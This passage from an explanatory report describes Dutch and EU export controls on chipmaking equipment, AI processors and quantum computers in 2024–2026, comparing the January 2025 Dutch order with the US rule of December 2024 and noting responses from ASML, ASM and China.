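The white paper offered four remedies. The EU could introduce controls without consensus in the international groupings if all member states agreed. Governments could discuss the politics of export controls in a new forum. They could coordinate their national lists better and notify one another before adopting them. The Commission could bring forward its evaluation of the regulation from 2026–2028 to 2025.

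The Dutch government's formal reply, *Kabinetsappreciatie witboek over Exportcontrole*, supported most of this but insisted that member states keep their powers. The government wanted member states, not the Commission, to lead the new forum. It also cautioned against using EU coordination for quick fixes, since the technical discussions in the international groupings take time for good reason.

Its most consequential answer concerned the first proposal. The EU could extend the list through ordinary legislation, but the Dutch considered this too slow and uncertain. The alternative was Article 17 of the regulation, which allows the Commission to update the list alone, by delegated act. But Article 17 ties such updates to commitments that member states have accepted as members of the international groupings, and if Russia blocks a decision, it is not clear that there is any commitment to carry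 out. The Dutch government admitted that using the article in this way would break with the existing interpretation and set a precedent that other countries would notice, but it was willing to explore the idea.

Members of the liberal party D66 asked whether Hungary could block a control on Russia's behalf if every member state had to agree. The government replied that the discussion was at a very early stage and that it would work for unity.

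### One list for 27 countries

The member states got around the legal difficulty by making the commitments themselves. On 23 May 2025 they informed the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025) argues that Article 17 covers such commitments even when the items are not yet on the Wassenaar Arrangement's list.

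This reading fits the wording of Article 17 but stretches its purpose. The article was meant for copying international decisions, and the Commission has now used it for items that no international decision covered. Because all 27 governments agreed, a challenge from any of them was unlikely. Their agreement also settled D66's question for this update, but a single government could still stop the next one.

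In a letter of 27 June 2025, the junior minister responsible for trade told parliament that the Netherlands was aiming for broad adoption of its October 2024 controls across the EU (Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2025).

The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September 2025. The European Parliament and the member states then had two months to object, as the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains. Neither did, and the list took effect on 15 November. The additions that lack international agreement have codes in a new "500" series, so the Dutch entry 4A906 became 4A506.

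The Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken (2025) then withdrew the whole October 2024 order in a new order of 20 November, which applied retroactively from 15 November. Customs converted existing licences automatically. NL900 was also no longer needed, because a similar EU-wide general licence, EU001, covers exports of items on the common list to the same countries. The Minister van Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking (2026) withdrew NL900 in March 2026, but companies that used it must still keep their records for seven years.

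### What changed in the move

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) differs from the Dutch order in places. Its AI-processor entry keeps the threshold of 6,000 but drops the condition about data exchange. A chip with a performance of 6,400 and connections of 400 gigabytes per second needed no licence under the Dutch order but now needs one throughout the EU. The entry is narrower in another respect, because it mentions only digital processing units, while the Dutch version also covered analogue ones.

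The EU entry appears to contain an arithmetic error. According to the entry, a chip can reach 6,000 with 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The first figure is correct, but 300 × 16 is only 4,800, so the second should be 375 trillion under the regulation's formula.

The EU list changed the scope of the controls somewhat more than the Dutch explanatory note states. According to the note, the only changes concern two products that no known Dutch company makes or exports. But the EU list also changed the controls on AI processors and added items with no equivalent in the Dutch table of old and new codes, including equipment for plating chips with cobalt.

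Part of the older Dutch list for chipmaking equipment also moved to the EU list. The most important item was immersion lithography machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, such as ASML's NXT:2000i. The EU list already had a lithography entry with a 45-nanometre limit, but it calculates a machine's smallest feature with a constant of 0.35, while the Dutch list uses 0.25. With the 0.35 constant, an immersion machine's smallest feature is about 50 nanometres, just outside the limit. The new entry uses the Dutch constant, so it covers these machines.

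| Item | List since 15 November 2025 | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | EU | 4A506 |
| AI processors | EU | 3A501.a.16 |
| Immersion machines, overlay up to 1.50 nm | EU | 3B501.f.1.b |
| ASML's 1970i and 1980i | Dutch | 3B801.f.6 |
| Metrology and inspection equipment | Dutch | 3B802.c |

The Dutch authorities still decide on exports from the Netherlands under both the national and EU lists, so ASML still applies to them to export the NXT:2000i. However, the Netherlands can no longer lift the controls on the NXT:2000i or quantum computers by itself, whereas a Dutch minister can still take the 1970i and 1980i off the national list by signing an order. Most of the newer entries for deposition equipment also stayed on the Dutch list, along with those for metrology and inspection equipment.

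## The January 2025 order on measurement, inspection and other chipmaking equipment

The third order dealt mainly with machines that check chips during production. It also covered upgrades for lithography machines, software for designing masks, and equipment for cleaning wafers and depositing films on them. Reinette Klever signed it on 13 January 2025, the gazette published it on 15 January, and it took effect on 1 April. Like the September 2024 order, it replaced the technical annex of the 2023 order, this time increasing the number of equipment entries from six to eighteen.

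### Why chip factories measure and inspect

A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and a fault in an early layer can ruin the layers printed on top of it. Factories therefore check wafers during production. Metrology machines measure the patterns, and inspection machines detect defects such as broken lines or stray particles.

One property that metrology machines measure is overlay, which is how well a newly printed layer lines up with the layer beneath. The factory measures it after printing the layer and developing the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that holds the new pattern. If the error is too large, the factory can strip off the photoresist and print the layer again, but only before it etches the pattern into the wafer. The factory also sends the measurements back to the lithography machine, which adjusts its alignment for later wafers.

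These measurements matter most when a chipmaker uses multiple exposures to make advanced chips on older DUV machines. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) gives this as the reason for controlling overlay metrology. With a better metrology machine, a Chinese factory could get more precise results from a 1980i it already owns.

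### The metrology and inspection entry

Entry 3B802.c has two parts. The first, as set out in the Staatscourant, covers systems for finding or inspecting defects on patterned wafers at least 300 millimetres across. A system needs a licence if its maker designed or adapted it to find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller and it uses at least one of the following:

- a light source with a wavelength below 400 nanometres, which means ultraviolet light;
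- an electron beam with a resolution of 1.65 nanometres or better;
- a cold field emission source, which uses a strong electric field to pull electrons from an unheated tip;
- two or more electron-beam sources.

Optical systems scan a wafer faster than electron beams, but electron beams can show smaller defects. The last condition is based on the number of electron sources, so, read literally, it does not cover a machine that splits the electrons from one source into several beams. Such a machine could still need a licence because of its resolution.

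The size limit for wafers excludes equipment that works only with the 200-millimetre wafers common in older factories. The limit for defects is less selective. Van Gerven (2025), in *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list*, reports, citing ASML, that the most advanced factories deal with defects below 10 nanometres. The entry therefore also covers machines well behind the state of the art.

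The second part covers systems that measure overlay or focus on product wafers after the factory has developed the photoresist or etched the pattern. They must be accurate to 0.5 nanometres or better, about a third of the 1.4-nanometre overlay error of ASML's NXT:2000i. They must also work from images of the pattern or from the way it diffracts light, and have one of two further features:

- The maker designed the system to fit into a track, the machine that coats wafers with photoresist and develops it. The factory can then measure wafers without moving them to a separate machine.
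- The system can change the wavelength of its light and take a measurement within 25 milliseconds.

The order names no products. Van Gerven points out that ASML sells both optical and electron-beam inspection equipment. Judging by product type, its eScan electron-beam machines may fall under the first part, and its YieldStar machines, which measure overlay from diffracted light, under the second, but each model's status depends on its exact specifications. Nearfield Instruments, a Dutch company that scans wafers with a tiny physical probe, appears to be unaffected because the entry mentions only light and electrons.

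The controls on these machines are narrower than those on lithography in one respect. The heading for lithography and other production equipment includes specially designed parts, but the heading for metrology does not, and the annex has no matching entries for metrology software or technology. Under this order, ASML apparently needs a licence to export a listed inspection machine but not to send a spare part or software update for one a customer already has.

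### Upgrades and mask software

Entry 3B801.f.7 covers equipment that raises the output of a listed immersion machine by at least 1 per cent, measured in wafers per hour over any period. For a machine that prints 250 wafers an hour, an extra 2.5 wafers an hour is enough. Because the period can be any length, the entry might also cover equipment that raises average output by reducing breakdowns.

The order already required licences for specially designed parts for these machines. The new entry makes it harder to avoid the controls by arguing that an upgrade is not such a part. Output matters because a machine that must expose a layer four times instead of once can finish only about a quarter as many wafers at that step. A factory that cannot buy more machines can make up some of the loss by speeding up those it has.

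Another new entry, 3D809, covers computational lithography software for DUV masks. When features are smaller than the wavelength of the light, the image on the wafer differs from the pattern on the mask. The software predicts the distortion and changes the mask to compensate, for example by adding small shapes at the corners of a feature. It can also help divide a dense pattern among several masks. The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that such software lets DUV machines print features below 40 nanometres, and notes that existing controls covered only the equivalent EUV software.

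Unlike the metrology entry, 3D809 has no performance threshold. It applies to any computational lithography software designed or adapted for DUV masks, including masks for older chips. ASML sells such software through Brion, a Californian company it bought in 2007. The entry applies only to exports from the Netherlands, so it may not cover all of ASML's sales of this software.

### Cleaning and deposition equipment

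The order added two entries for cleaning equipment. One covers machines that remove polymer residue and copper oxide to prepare for depositing copper in a vacuum. The other covers multi-chamber or multi-station machines that remove oxides or contamination from a surface without using liquids.

Seven new entries cover deposition, the process of building up thin films on a wafer. They matter most to ASM International, a company in Almere that specialises in this equipment, particularly for atomic layer deposition. Entry 3B801.d.3 covers machines that use this method to deposit molybdenum, ruthenium or a combination of the two. Such a machine needs a licence if it meets two conditions:

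1. Its source for the metal-bearing chemical can operate above 75 °C. The source may be outside the machine, since some factories keep toxic materials in a separate room.
2. Its chamber can use a hydrogen-containing gas at a pressure of at least 4 kilopascals, about 4 per cent of atmospheric pressure. The gas reacts with the chemical to leave the metal behind.

Chipmakers want these metals because they conduct well in very narrow lines, and the American rule links them to advanced memory chips. Another entry covers machines that grow tungsten or molybdenum only where the chipmaker wants it, without a barrier layer underneath, which would take up space that the metal could fill.

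The other five entries concern insulating films. Three cover films placed between closely spaced features to reduce electrical interference. The remaining two cover films for the capacitors that store data in DRAM, a computer's working memory. As the capacitors shrink, they need better insulators in deeper and narrower holes. The stricter entry applies to holes at least 200 times as deep as they are wide, which the Bureau of Industry and Security associates with future memory chips that stack cells in three dimensions.

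For cleaning and deposition equipment, the order also covers specially designed software and the technology needed to develop, produce or use the machines. This may affect ASM even when it does not ship a machine from the Netherlands. ASM also manufactures in Singapore, and it needs no Dutch licence to ship a machine from there, but it does need one to send the technology for building a listed machine from Almere to Singapore.

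The order also widened the entry for machines that grow crystalline silicon layers. The September version, published in the Staatscourant, covered only machines that kept wafers in a high vacuum or inert gas between steps. The new version dropped that condition, as the United States had done six weeks earlier. Both governments also began stating the temperature limit in kelvin.

### The American rule of December 2024

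Most of the new Dutch entries closely follow an American rule that took effect on 2 December 2024. The thresholds for inspection and overlay measurement are identical. Some other entries differ slightly. The American entry for upgrades requires an increase of more than 1 per cent, while the Dutch one requires at least 1 per cent. The American entry for dry cleaning, unlike the Dutch one, does not require several chambers or stations.

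The two countries differ more in which exports need a licence. The United States requires a licence to send the more specialised machines to China, Macau and certain other countries. For equipment that factories also use to make older chips, it requires a licence only when the buyer has a "footnote 5" mark on the Entity List, an American list of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions. The mark identifies organisations that the US government links to advanced chipmaking in China.

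| Equipment | Dutch entry | American entry | American licence needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect inspection | 3B802.c.1 | 3B993.q.1 | Footnote 5 buyers |
| Overlay and focus measurement | 3B802.c.2 | 3B993.q.2.b | Footnote 5 buyers |
| Lithography upgrades | 3B801.f.7 | 3B993.f.3 | Footnote 5 buyers |
| DUV mask software | 3D809 | 3D993.c | Footnote 5 buyers |
| Molybdenum and ruthenium deposition | 3B801.d.3 | 3B001.d.18 | China, Macau and certain other countries |

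The Dutch order covers exports of all this equipment to every country outside the EU, but it leaves out some items on the American list, such as machines that measure a wafer's shape before exposure and machines that measure three-dimensional transistors.

The American rule could also apply to listed equipment made abroad if the manufacturer used certain American technology, or if the equipment contained a chip made with certain American tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that every chip was made with such tools, so the rule would cover almost any modern machine on the list.

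Exports from the Netherlands were exempt. The rule lists 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, in supplement no. 4 to part 742 of the US export regulations. The exemption has two parts:

- **Countrywide controls.** Under sections 742.4(a)(4)(ii) and 742.6(a)(6)(i), a company in a listed country can export a foreign-made machine without an American licence. The company must not have its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another restricted country.
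- **Footnote 5 controls.** Section 744.11(a)(2)(v) sets out which exports of foreign-made equipment need a licence. A Dutch-owned company's exports from the Netherlands are not among them.

The exemption depends on both where the machine ships from and who owns the exporter. ASML needs a Dutch licence but not an American one to send a listed inspection machine from Veldhoven to a footnote 5 factory in China. A Dutch-owned company sending an equivalent machine from Singapore, which is not on the list of 33, needs an American licence instead. The exemption also does not cover moving a machine within China to a new user with a footnote 5 mark.

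The Netherlands did not need the January order to keep control of its own exports, because the American rule of December 2024 exempted it by name. The October 2023 rule had exempted the 1970i and 1980i only if the exporting country listed them. The Dutch order created a licence requirement for exports that the United States had exempted. The day after the December rule took effect, van Gerven (2024) warned in *ASM, ASML and Nexperia not impacted by new US semicon export crackdown* that the Dutch government might adopt the same restrictions, as it had before.

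The matching thresholds make it very likely that the two governments coordinated or that the Dutch copied the American text. They do not show whether Washington applied pressure, though it had some leverage because it could remove the Netherlands from the list of exempt countries. The bureau justified the exemption partly by noting that the listed governments had the authority to control the equipment themselves.

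### The government's reasons

Klever cited "increased security risks associated with the uncontrolled export" of this equipment in the Dutch government's announcement. She repeated her September argument that buyers could combine such equipment with technology from other countries. The announcement gives no example of what had increased the risk. The order's explanatory note attributes the changes to the latest technological insights and does not mention the American rule.

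The government said the order covered only a "very limited number" of technologies and goods. That is a plausible description of its effect on Dutch business because, according to the explanatory note, very few companies export the equipment and it makes up a small part of their product ranges. The note gives no estimate of licence applications, but the government expected less paperwork than from earlier changes. "Very limited" is less convincing for the list itself, because the number of equipment entries tripled and the mask software entry has no performance threshold.

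Klever gave companies eleven weeks' notice, compared with one day in September. According to the note, this was to give industry time to prepare, and existing licences would remain valid until they expired. The American exemption probably made the longer wait easier, because this time ASML did not need American licences to ship from the Netherlands in the meantime.

### Responses from companies and China

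ASML expected "no additional impact" beyond what it had announced in December, according to AFP's *Dutch and US tighten controls on advanced chips tech to curb flow* (2025). Its share price barely moved. In December, ASML had said that any effect of the American rule would fall within its existing forecast of €30 billion to €35 billion in sales for 2025. That range was wide enough to absorb a substantial loss, so ASML's response to the Dutch order does not rule one out.

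ASML's larger concern in December was lithography. The United States had added more Chinese factories to its restricted list, and ASML warned that the Dutch authorities might also restrict exports of its immersion machines to those factories. The January order did not settle whether they would, because its annex lists equipment rather than factories.

Techzine also named ASM as a company affected by the Dutch order. In December, ASM (2024) had already found the American rule largely in line with its assumptions and kept its 2025 revenue target of €3.2 billion to €3.6 billion. It expected sales in China to fall in 2025 and warned that controls on equipment it does not make could affect it indirectly, according to XM's *ASM International reaffirms outlook despite new US export restrictions*. A Chinese factory that cannot get the other machines for a new production line may also buy fewer from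 ASM. These forecasts cover the whole company and predate the Dutch order, so they include no separate figure for its effect.

A Dutch trade ministry spokesperson played down the order, saying that minor rule changes would happen occasionally as technology developed, according to Reuters' *Netherlands to expand export controls on semiconductor equipment* (2025). China's commerce ministry, however, expressed "high concern" to the Netherlands and urged it to respect market principles and "the spirit of contract", AFP reported.
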